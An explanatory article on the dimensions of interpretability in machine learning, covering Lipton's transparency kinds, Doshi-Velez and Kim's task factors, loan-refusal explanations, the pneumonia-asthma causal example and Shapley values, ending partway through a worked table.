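# Dimensions of interpretability in machine learning: causality, trust, fidelity and user expertise

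## What interpretability means in machine learning

Interpretability is the degree to which a given person can understand a machine learning model or its outputs. A doctor may want to know why a program marked a scan as cancerous, or a bank customer may want to know why the bank turned down a loan. The program's overall accuracy doesn't explain either decision. Scientists were already fitting linear regressions, which are among the easiest models to understand, in the early nineteenth century. But interpretability took off as a research field only around 2015, according to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*.

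*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into a prediction $f_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. A bank's lending model takes in facts about an applicant, called features, such as income, number of late payments and existing debt, and returns a probability that the applicant will repay. In supervised learning, the most common kind in practice, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the predictions fit a large set of past cases with known answers, here old loans and whether the borrower repaid. The developers then test the model on cases they left out of training. A decision rule turns the prediction into an action, such as lending only if the probability of repayment is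 above a certain level.

Nothing in that procedure requires the finished function to make sense to anybody. When it does not, people call it a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary. A deep neural network may need millions of multiplications for a single prediction, and publishing all its parameters would not help a reader much. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is a black box because its owner keeps the formula private. Secrecy affects only people without access to the formula, so a bank's analysts can understand a simple lending model that is a black box to its customers.

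### A definition and its gaps

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". The definition is sensible, but nearly every word of it must be made more specific before anyone can apply it to an actual model.

Whether a model can be presented in "understandable terms" to "a human" depends on who that person is. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, calls the person who assesses a model the judge, and points out that two judges can form quite different ideas of how the same model works. They may also want different things from it. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a lender where a loan officer wants to check individual recommendations,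 an applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, and an executive mostly wants assurance that the model is reasonable in general. These three will also differ in which terms they understand, since a debt ratio means something to the officer but possibly nothing to the applicant.

The definition also doesn't specify what a person should be able to do once they have understood. Molnar's chapter *Interpretability* gives two other definitions that do. The first is the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision, and the second is the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result. These are different abilities. A broker who has watched a bank refuse hundreds of applications, for example, may predict the next refusal very well without knowing what causes it.

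Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". Rudin thinks an all-purpose definition is impossible because what counts as interpretable depends on the domain. The formal problem was still open in June 2026, when *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) wrote the requirement as a constraint that a function $f$ be interpretable for a target entity $h$, and set out to supply the missing conditions. Including $h$ is at least an improvement on requiring only that $f$ be "interpretable". Because the concept is vague, much of the literature breaks it into separate dimensions.

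Researchers also differ on how "explainability" relates to "interpretability". Gambhir and colleagues, who write for physicists, reserve "interpretability" for a model's structure and use "explainability" for the link between that structure and what scientists already know about the subject. Arya and colleagues use the two words more or less interchangeably. An explanation, in the ordinary sense, is anything shown to a person to help them understand a model or one of its outputs.

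### Reading the model, or explaining it afterwards

Some models, such as a short decision tree or a linear model with a handful of features, need no separate explanation because a person can read them directly. Lenders have long used such models. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and that FICO cites interpretability as a reason for the choice. The inputs include the average age of an applicant's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments.

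Developers can instead train whichever model predicts best and use a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after training and separately from the model's own computation. They can change either the model or the explanation method without changing the other, and they give up no predictive power. Rudin objects that such an explanation may not match what the model computes, and argues that for high-stakes decisions people should build readable models from the start.

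The line between the two approaches is not firm. Lipton observes that a sufficiently deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, so a model from a "readable" family is not necessarily easy to follow. *Methods Overview*, another of Molnar's chapters, gives an example where the approaches overlap. One prediction of a linear regression can be explained by multiplying each feature's value by its coefficient and subtracting that feature's average effect across the data. This produces Shapley values, a way of dividing a prediction fairly among the features, which most people class as a post-hoc method for black boxes.

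### One refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year because its black-box model predicts too low a chance of repayment. The bank could offer several very different kinds of post-hoc explanation.

A feature attribution assigns each feature a number for its contribution to the output. In an example from *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), income is the most important feature in the decision about an applicant, and credit card debt contributes nothing. The applicant learns which features influenced the decision, but not how to change the outcome.

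A surrogate is a simpler model that analysts train to imitate the black box. They run many loan applications through the black box, record its decisions, and fit a small decision tree to those decisions rather than to whether borrowers repaid. The branch that leads to the applicant's refusal might then be "income under £40,000 and a late payment in the past year".

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a person who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with an income of £45,000 and everything else the same. Giving this explanation doesn't require describing how the model works internally. Usually many such explanations are true, and the one with the smallest change is not always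 the most helpful, because some facts about a person are much harder to change than others.

An explanation by example points to similar cases. A demonstration that accompanies the software toolkit in *AI Explainability 360* (2021) shows a loan officer past customers who resemble the applicant, along with their repayment outcomes. This kind of explanation is less useful to the applicant. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) describes an applicant who learns only that their credit score resembled somebody else's, which might help an engineer but has little or no value to the applicant.

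These explanations can also conflict. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) examines four refused loans for which importance weights suggested that the loan amount was the main reason. In one of them, the amount differed from the average by 16,122, but from the amount a model predicted for that applicant by only 123. On the second comparison, the loan amount hardly looks like relevant evidence. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the applicant with different people.

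The refused loan also illustrates the difference between local and global explanations. A local explanation concerns a single output, such as this applicant's refusal. A global explanation concerns the whole model, for example which features matter most across all applications. The attribution, the counterfactual and the similar cases above are local. The decision tree is global if the analysts fitted it to applications of every kind, but they could make a local surrogate by fitting it only to cases close to this applicant's. The two kinds of explanation are easy to confuse. Income may have the most influence on the model's decisions on average, even if a particular refusal was due to two missed payments. An applicant who receives only the global explanation might then try to earn more, without learning that the missed payments were the reason. A regulator checking the lender's general conduct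 needs a global explanation, because even many local ones may not show how the model behaves overall.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between a model's performance on the test set and the real consequences of using it. The usual performance measures need only the predictions and the right answers, so someone who has that score and still wants an interpretation must care about something the score leaves out. A hiring model, for example, should serve productivity, ethics and legality together, but nobody knows how to write a function that measures ethics. If developers could write one, they could put it into the training objective and would not need to inspect the model for ethics.

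A model can have this kind of mismatch and still achieve an excellent score. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a hypothetical collection of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on it may label anything orange a basketball, and it will still do well on held-out photographs because they come from the same collection. Molnar's *Introduction* cites a real case in which a whale detector relied on artefacts in the audio files and not on the sound itself, with no loss of test performance.

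Lipton's inference shows that people want something beyond accuracy, but not that an interpretation will provide it. Lipton acknowledges that some people may simply feel more at ease with a model they understand.

Doshi-Velez and Kim attribute the need for interpretability to incompleteness, meaning that the formal statement of the problem omits part of what people want from the system. They distinguish this from uncertainty, which engineers can quantify and reason about, as when a system estimates a missile's position from several sensor readings. Incompleteness produces a bias that nobody has quantified. In the lending case, a 70% chance of repayment is a form of uncertainty, and the bank can set an interest rate to account for it. If the bank also wants to lend fairly but has not worked out what fairness requires, more repayment data will not settle that question.

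Their other examples also involve incomplete problem statements. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so they cannot test them all. Designers may build a clinical system to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. An explanation gives a person the chance to notice such omissions.

The need for interpretability should therefore shrink as people get better at stating what they want. Doshi-Velez and Kim make this point about parts of fairness and privacy research, where formal criteria allowed rigorous work to proceed without interpretability. Leblanc argues that even a reader who can follow every step of a lending model cannot certify that it is fair, because the model may exclude an applicant's sex and still recover it from harmless-looking features through relationships nobody knows about. Certifying fairness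 requires statistics. Interpretability seems better suited to finding a gap between what people want and what a model does than to proving that none remains.

The argument also implies that some systems need no explanation, and Doshi-Velez and Kim give ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. They exempt a system if unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use well enough to trust it despite its imperfections. Collision avoidance can qualify only under the second condition. Ad servers presumably qualify because little is at stake, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also lists online advertising among the low-stakes uses for which the field developed.

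Ad servers were a bad example of systems with "no significant consequences." In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads to see whom the platform would show them to. Their job ads had identical targeting, but in the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for jobs at taxi companies reached an audience that was 75% Black. Ali and colleagues say the results cover only the ads they ran, but American law prohibits discrimination in advertising for jobs, housing and credit.

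The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has since taken a similar view. On 18 February 2025, it found that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that Facebook's owner, Meta, should have monitored and adjusted it, as Dotto (2025) reported for CNN in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. Global Witness, the campaign group behind the investigation, had called on regulators to open the black box in *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm*. Meta replied that it does not let advertisers target job ads by gender. This does not address the problem, because Ali and colleagues measured skew even with neutral targeting.

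The incompleteness argument still holds fairly well in this case. Facebook's system was designed to show relevant ads, not to ensure equal access to job ads, and the problem arose from that omission. But the idea of exempting a whole type of system fails, because the same ad server can deliver ads for both shoes and jobs.

Ali and colleagues found the skew without access to Facebook's algorithm, by counting who saw each ad, which complicates the conclusion that Facebook needed an interpretable model. Counting may be enough to show that a problem exists, once somebody has thought of the right thing to count. To find the source, they ran ads with stereotypically male and female pictures made more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square. Delivery still differed according to the hidden picture. Viewers could not have been reacting to images they could not see, so the likely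 source was Facebook's automated classification of the image. Many post-hoc explanation methods also work by changing one input and watching the output.

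## How researchers divide interpretability into dimensions

A loan officer, an applicant and an executive want different things from an interpretable credit model, so a model that satisfies one may not satisfy the others. Researchers have therefore tried to list the different things people mean by interpretability. Later surveys have drawn on three such lists, published between 2016 and 2018.

### Lipton's aims and kinds of transparency

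Lipton noticed that many papers called their models interpretable without explaining what they meant, and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas. He first identified five reasons people give for wanting interpretability, including trust and causality. Trust can mean anything from confidence in a model's accuracy to feeling at ease with it. People who cite causality hope that a model's associations will suggest causes for scientists to test.

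Another aim is transferability, which means that a model keeps working in conditions unlike those that produced its training data. A good test score is weak evidence of this, because the test cases usually come from the same dataset. Lipton gives the example of a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for other patients. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, these patients would lose the treatment that had protected them, and the pattern would no longer hold. People can also break a pattern on purpose. For example, a credit applicant can improve their debt ratio by requesting a higher credit limit and spending the same as before, which doesn't make them any more able to repay.

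Informativeness is the aim when a person uses a model's output to help make a decision. Lipton compares this to a PhD student asking an adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the student can't combine that answer with what they already know. A diagnostic model is more informative if it also shows the doctor similar past cases.

The last aim is fair and ethical decisions. Lipton adds that people should be able to contest a decision, so an explanation should make falsifiable claims. These aims can conflict. Developers might use transparent models to win doctors' trust, but if those models predict less well, they could set back the longer-term goal of better health care.

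Lipton then asks what makes a model transparent, meaning that people can understand how it works. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency.

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output from its inputs and whatever they can see of the model. Lipton's strict version requires the person to work through every calculation in a reasonable time, using the inputs and parameters. Even this version is ambiguous, because a large model may need little work for one prediction. A balanced decision tree with 1,024 endpoints needs only ten yes-or-no questions to reach a prediction, but nobody could keep the whole tree in mind.

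Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, one branch of a decision tree might contain "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warns that such meanings can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

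Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks.

The common claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks does not always hold under these definitions. Suppose a linear model has 10,000 features, and a small network has five inputs, three hidden units and one output. One prediction takes 10,000 multiplications with the linear model and 18 with the network, plus some additions and a simple function at each unit. At ten seconds per multiplication, the multiplications would take a person nearly 28 hours for the linear model and three minutes for the network. People will disagree about what counts as a "reasonable" time, but Lipton points out that human abilities are limited enough to keep this disagreement within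 a few orders of magnitude. A large enough model of any family will therefore take too long to work through by hand. The linear model still has the advantage in algorithmic transparency, so which model is more interpretable depends on the definition.

This comparison is a bit unfair to linear models, since few people have to choose between a giant linear model and a tiny network. Lipton makes a better argument by comparing models of similar accuracy. Linear models often need heavily engineered features to match deep networks, which can work from nearly raw data. A developer who chooses the linear model may therefore gain algorithmic transparency but lose decomposability, because the engineered features no longer mean much.

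In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 contributions, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) treat the three kinds as nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This is wrong under Lipton's definitions. A linear model with three obscure engineered inputs is simulatable because it is easy to calculate by hand, but it isn't decomposable if nobody knows what the inputs mean. The nesting works only because Barredo Arrieta and colleagues change the definitions. They define algorithmic transparency mainly as understanding how a model gets from an input to an output.

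They also expand the five aims to nine by adding confidence, accessibility, interactivity and privacy awareness. Informativeness is a goal in more than 100 of the works they reviewed, causality in only seven and privacy awareness in one.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, assign each method they test one main kind of transparency. They label decision trees simulatable, linear regression decomposable, and k-nearest neighbours (which predicts from the most similar past cases) algorithmically transparent. Using one label per method is convenient for a summary table, but it gives a deep tree the same label as a short one.

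### Factors of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim started from tasks and suggested that a system for preventing medical errors at the bedside and one for finding inappropriate language on social media might need similar explanations, because both involve a fairly quick decision about a specific case. A scientist studying a large biological dataset has a more abstract goal and may have days to look at the results.

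They proposed four factors that could make tasks similar in this way. One is scope, meaning whether the user needs a global or a local explanation. Another is incompleteness, meaning which part of the problem statement is incomplete and how seriously. With a self-driving car, for example, one person may be generally curious about how it makes decisions, while an engineer may want to check a list of sensor readings that would make it leave the road by 10 cm. Somebody who wants to check for "safe urban driving" in general is somewhere in between. The other two factors are the time available and the user's expertise.

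Their five factors for methods all concern cognitive chunks, the units of information that a person handles as one item:

- the form of the chunks, such as raw features, meaningful groups of features or typical examples
- the number of chunks
- compositionality, or whether the chunks have a structure such as a hierarchy
- how the chunks combine, for example whether raising one input always pushes the output in the same direction (monotonicity)
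- uncertainty, and how well people understand it.

These may interact. One typical example can hold much more information than one feature, so an explanation with three examples is not necessarily simpler than one with ten features.

In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) kept scope, time and expertise as the dimensions of interpretability, and left out incompleteness and the five factors for methods. They separately list interpretability itself, accuracy and fidelity as requirements for an interpretable model. Accuracy measures how well a model's outputs match the right answers, while fidelity measures how well a surrogate's outputs match those of the black box. If the black box wrongly refuses a good borrower, a surrogate with perfect fidelity will refuse the same borrower. Guidotti and colleagues also list further requirements,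 including fairness, privacy and the ability to handle large datasets.

### Four kinds of item

The three lists mix aims, properties of models, properties of explanations, and conditions of use. An aim is something people want to achieve with a system, such as fair lending. A property of a model is something a person can establish by examining or running the model, while a property of an explanation describes what the user sees. A condition of use is a fact about the user or the task.

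The table sorts the items by their meaning in each source. Doshi-Velez and Kim's entries in the first two rows come from a separate list of qualities that interpretability can help people check. Their nine factors are in the last two rows.

| Kind of item | Lipton | Doshi-Velez and Kim | Guidotti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Trust; causality; transferability; informativeness; fair and ethical decisions | Trust; causality; fairness; privacy; usability | Trust; fairness; privacy; usability |
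| Property of a model | Simulatability; decomposability; algorithmic transparency | Reliability; robustness | Scope; interpretability; accuracy; reliability; robustness; causality; scalability; generality |
| Property of an explanation | Form of post-hoc explanation: text, visualisation, local explanation or example | Form of chunks; number of chunks; compositionality; interactions between chunks; uncertainty | Fidelity |
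| Condition of use | None | Scope; incompleteness; time; expertise | Time; expertise |

Some of these placements are debatable. Simulatability depends partly on the person simulating the model. The number of chunks describes an explanation, but it also describes the model if the model is a short decision tree that people read directly.

Scope and causality appear in different rows for different sources. Doshi-Velez and Kim treat scope as a requirement of the task, while Guidotti and colleagues treat it as how much of a model people can understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim treat causality as an aim because it concerns what would happen in the real world. Guidotti and colleagues use the word for whether controlled changes to the input affect the model's behaviour, which concerns only the model.

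Because these items are of different kinds, a model cannot be rated high or low on all of them. For example, a bank could shorten its decision tree or give loan officers twenty minutes per case instead of two. Either change might help an officer understand a refusal, but only the first changes the model, and neither makes the lending fair.

Sorting what evaluations examine into categories can also expose gaps in research. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) uses categories for the user, the explanation, the model, the task and its environment, and the study design. It lists trustworthiness separately for models and explanations. Of the 21 comparative studies it reviews, 15 measured trust in the model, but only 3 of the 17 that included explanations measured trust in the explanation.

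Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018), in *What is Interpretable?*, instead divide interpretability into two dimensions, comprehensibility and trustworthiness, and require both. They argue that a model is of limited value if doctors understand it but will not use it. This is a good reason to care about trust, but not to make it part of interpretability. If doctors distrust a poor model because they understand it well enough to see that it is poor, the model counts as less interpretable under this definition.

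### The matrix behind the word "dimension"

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim used the word "dimensions" in its mathematical sense. They imagined a matrix with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and a measurement in each cell of how well people did the task with that method. One cell might record how much a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia in American patients under 30. Researchers would then use matrix factorisation to look for a small number of hidden factors, or dimensions, that explain the measurements. Streaming services can use the same technique to predict a viewer's rating of a film from other people's ratings.

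A small invented example shows how this works. Each number is the rise in correct answers, in percentage points, compared with having no explanation.

| Task | Short rule | Similar past cases | Full decision tree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bedside alert | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Loan review | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Gene study | 3 | 6 | 15 |

Factorisation looks for a few numbers $u_{ik}$ for each task $i$ and $v_{jk}$ for each method $j$ such that the measurement $M_{ij}$ is approximately

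$$M_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{r} u_{ik}v_{jk}.$$

Here $r$ is the number of dimensions. If $r$ were 1, each row would be a multiple of the others, and with positive numbers every task would rank the methods in the same order. Interpretability could then be measured on a single scale. In this table, the short rule is the best method at the bedside and the worst in the gene study, so one dimension is not enough.

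Two dimensions fit the table exactly if the bedside alert has the values (3, 0), the loan review (2, 1) and the gene study (0, 3), and the short rule has (4, 1), the similar cases (3, 2) and the full tree (1, 5). For the loan review with a short rule, the formula gives 2 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 9, as in the table. The first dimension might be called "need for speed" and the second "need for detail".

The factors can also predict results for a new task. Suppose researchers test social media moderators with only two of the methods, and find a gain of 13 points from the short rule and 11 from similar cases. The only task values that fit are (3, 1), which are close to those of the bedside alert. The formula then predicts a gain of 3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 8 points from the full tree. The factors save no effort in a table this small, but with 100 tasks and 50 methods, two dimensions would summarise 5,000 cells with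 300 numbers.

The mathematics does not determine the names "speed" and "detail", or even the values. The tasks could instead have the values (3, 3), (2, 3) and (0, 3), and the methods (3, 1), (1, 2) and (−4, 5), which reproduce all nine cells just as well. But the second value is now the same for every task, so the name "need for detail" no longer fits. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected this difficulty, and described interpreting the factors as a repeated process of guessing what they mean and checking the guess.

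The main obstacle is that the measurements are expensive, since every cell requires an experiment in a real application. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore called for shared repositories of problems that come with access to human experts, such as a set of loan cases in which a system must help a lawyer look for discrimination.

### Untested hypotheses

The nine factors were guesses about what such a matrix would reveal. Doshi-Velez and Kim put "Hypothesis" in the headings of both lists, called the lists non-exhaustive, and suggested testing the factors one at a time in cheaper experiments with simulated tasks. They also encouraged researchers to start describing their work in terms of the factors to create a shared language, which probably helped the lists spread before anyone had tested them.

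A year later, Guidotti and colleagues credited Doshi-Velez and Kim but presented scope, time and expertise simply as dimensions that "characterize the interpretability of the model". In the same passage, they noted that none of the works they reviewed included real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) then stated that the time available to the user "is critical" and cited Guidotti and colleagues for the point that quick decisions need simple explanations. The claim became firmer at each step without any new evidence.

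*Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) turns the four task factors into questions that every developer of an interpretable model should answer. This is harmless as a checklist, and asking how much time users have is sensible whether or not time is a separate dimension. But the paper then lists a different set of dimensions: faithfulness, stability, comprehensibility and trustworthiness. *Explanation from Specification* (Naik and Turán, 2020) is more careful, calling the factorisation an interesting hypothesis. It proposes asking users directly what kind of explanation they need, then designing a method to provide it.

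Nobody seems to have filled the matrix with results from real tasks. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) observed that existing experiments usually compared a new model with a competitor and rarely identified which properties of an explanation matter most in which contexts.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online to test six feature attribution methods for images in three scenarios. In the first, a classifier used the background to tell huskies from wolves. In the second, a model sorted leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third used photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, half of which the model had misclassified. Participants studied examples of the model's predictions, with or without heatmaps showing which parts of the image mattered, and then predicted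 the model's output for new images without heatmaps. Colin and colleagues divided the accuracy of participants who had trained with heatmaps by the accuracy of those who had trained without them, so a score of 1 means the heatmaps gave no benefit.

The best method changed with the scenario. Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, had the highest score for huskies and wolves, 1.34, and the lowest for ImageNet, 0.90. This resembles the reversal in the invented table, though the order on ImageNet may mean little because no method scored above 1.00 there. The results show more clearly that heatmaps helped with some tasks and not with others. For leaves, all six methods scored between 1.05 and 1.13.

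These 18 cells still fall far short of the original proposal. The participants predicted a classifier's outputs rather than using it to do a job. They were all online workers doing a task that took a few minutes, so the experiment could not show whether expertise or available time matters. A matrix with three rows can also yield at most three dimensions, however many methods it includes.

Researchers have filled much larger tables with other measurements. Billa and colleagues tested their methods on 216 datasets, but recorded predictive performance because they thought interpretability could not be compared objectively across model classes. Doshi-Velez and Kim's matrix would avoid that problem by measuring how well people do the task, but this requires human participants. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) measured how much interpretations change when the data is slightly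 disturbed, and found that no method was consistently the most stable across datasets. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) includes a table of methods against five qualities, including faithfulness and human interpretability, but its entries are recommendations about what to evaluate rather than results.

Other researchers have looked for hidden factors in ratings and scores of explanations. They have not agreed even on the number:

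- *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) analysed human ratings together with automatic scores and settled on four factors. All the human ratings of the explanations fell into one factor, and two measures of explanation length fell into another.
- *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) extracted three factors from seven human ratings, which together covered 65.9% of the variance. The first alone covered about 40.5%.
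- *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) used no human ratings and found two factors, stability and sensitivity to the output being explained.

The disagreement is unsurprising because factor analysis can find patterns only in the measurements that go into it. If every participant has unlimited time, for example, time pressure cannot emerge as a factor. These results give some support to the idea that explanation quality has more than one dimension, but they are not a test of the specific dimensions proposed in 2017.

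### A few principles instead of a list

Some researchers think the lists are long because the field lacks a theory. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) propose a single formal definition, under which a model is interpretable to a user if the two reach matching results from the same inputs. They claim it covers the informal definitions already in use.

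In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) expand this to four principles, which they hypothesise are sufficient. The user must be able to predict the model's outputs. The model should keep only the information it needs for the task, its variables should represent what the user takes them to represent, and its structure should be one the user can reason about.

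Many familiar properties would then follow from the principles. Sparsity, the use of few features or parameters, is one way to discard unnecessary information. Fidelity and faithfulness would follow from shared meanings. Monotonicity would matter only for users who reason in that way, which is how the theory accommodates differences in expertise. The 2026 paper on symmetries sketches how particular properties might follow, and calls on other researchers to derive the existing lists systematically from its principles. The number of principles is not settled either, since *The Standard Interpretable Model*, also led by Barbiero, uses three.

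## Causality: what an explanation says about the world and about the model

Causality is on all three lists of dimensions, but for Doshi-Velez and Kim it concerns the real world, and for Guidotti and colleagues only the model. When the credit applicant improves their debt ratio by getting a higher credit limit, the model's output changes, so the model passes Guidotti and colleagues' test, but it fails Doshi-Velez and Kim's because the applicant is no more able to repay. Almost every model passes Guidotti and colleagues' easier test, since a model that failed it would give everybody the same output.

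Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use the word in yet another way, for the effect of one part of a network on its output. People can therefore take an explanation as the answer to any of three questions:

- Does a feature cause the outcome in the world? For example, do people repay more often because their debts are lower?
- Does changing the input change the model's output? Would typing a lower debt into the application form raise the predicted chance of repayment?
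- Does an internal part of the model cause its output? Would switching off one unit of the network change the prediction?

The question about the world is the hardest to answer, because it requires either changing people's debts and seeing what happens or making strong assumptions about how the data arose. Lipton points out that there may always be an unobserved cause responsible for both a feature and the outcome. Anyone who can run the model can answer the other two questions by changing an input and running it again.

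*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes this distinction precise by treating each feature as two variables, the true value for the person and the value entered into the program. The two are normally equal, but an analyst can change the entered value without changing anything about the person. The entered values cause the program's output, regardless of the causal relationships outside the computer.

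### Why asthma lowered the predicted risk

The pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death shows how far apart the answers can be. The original account is by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.)

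A less accurate system that produced readable rules then learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk. This pattern arose because patients with asthma were treated aggressively, usually by immediate admission to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and get to a doctor faster.

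"Asthma lowers the risk" is true of the model, because changing the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" lowers the output. Some invented figures show why it is a bad guide to treatment. Suppose 11% of patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 5% die in intensive care, but 25% would die if the hospital sent them home. The records contain almost no patients with asthma who went home, so the model learns the 5%. This is a good forecast as long as the hospital goes on admitting them. To decide whom to admit, the hospital needs the other number:

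$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = 0.05, \qquad P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}, do(\text{send home})) = 0.25.$$

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the $do$ notation to mark a variable that someone sets rather than observes. If the hospital used the model for triage and sent these patients home, their death rate would rise fivefold. Testing the model on held-out patients would not reveal this danger, because those patients received the same intensive care.

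In those hospitals, asthma arguably did cause a lower death rate, because it led to intensive care, which led to survival. Calling the model right about correlation and wrong about causation is therefore too simple. The causal question is incomplete until we specify what happens to the treatment. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the models "incorrectly" learned that asthma lowers risk. Caruana put it better in a 2017 talk, saying that whether the pattern is right depends on how the model is used. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should keep the pattern, but it should be removed from a model that a hospital uses for triage.

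The researchers rejected the neural networks even though they knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, because they could not tell what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy is protective.

This worry turned out to be reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model, a generalised additive model, on records of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. Such a model adds up a separate score for each feature, and this version also scored a few pairs of features. A doctor can view each score as a graph. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It reproduced the asthma pattern and gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected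 that these had the same explanation as the asthma pattern but had not confirmed it.

A doctor can edit such a model by setting the asthma score to zero or making it positive. The size of a positive score has to come from medical judgement, because the records contain too few untreated patients with asthma to estimate it, and randomly sending some patients with asthma home untreated would be unethical. Caruana also warns that deleting the asthma column before training does not solve the problem, presumably because the model could recover much of the same information from features such as wheezing. He recommends keeping the column and editing what the model learns from it.

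In this case, readability let people see a pattern they knew enough to distrust, but it did not make the model causal. If the pattern had been equally misleading but medically plausible, the same graph might have reassured them.

### Shapley values and two identical features

Questions about a model's inputs can also have more than one answer when features are correlated, as asthma and wheezing are. Shapley values, probably the most widely used form of feature attribution, have this problem.

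The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its players. In machine learning, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. Imagine revealing the features one at a time and recording how much the expected output changes with each. The amounts depend on the order, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average over all possible orders. For feature $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ features, this is

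$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly those features come before $i$. The values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

The formula does not specify how to calculate $v(S)$. A model cannot run with missing inputs, so someone has to choose values for the absent features. They can draw these values independently of the known ones or infer them from the known ones.

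Janzing and colleagues show the consequence with a model that has two features and returns the first, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data, each feature is 0 or 1 with probability one half, and the two are always equal. The average output is 0.5. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the features.

| Known features | Expected output, absent feature drawn independently | Expected output, absent feature inferred |
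|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 0.5 | 1 |
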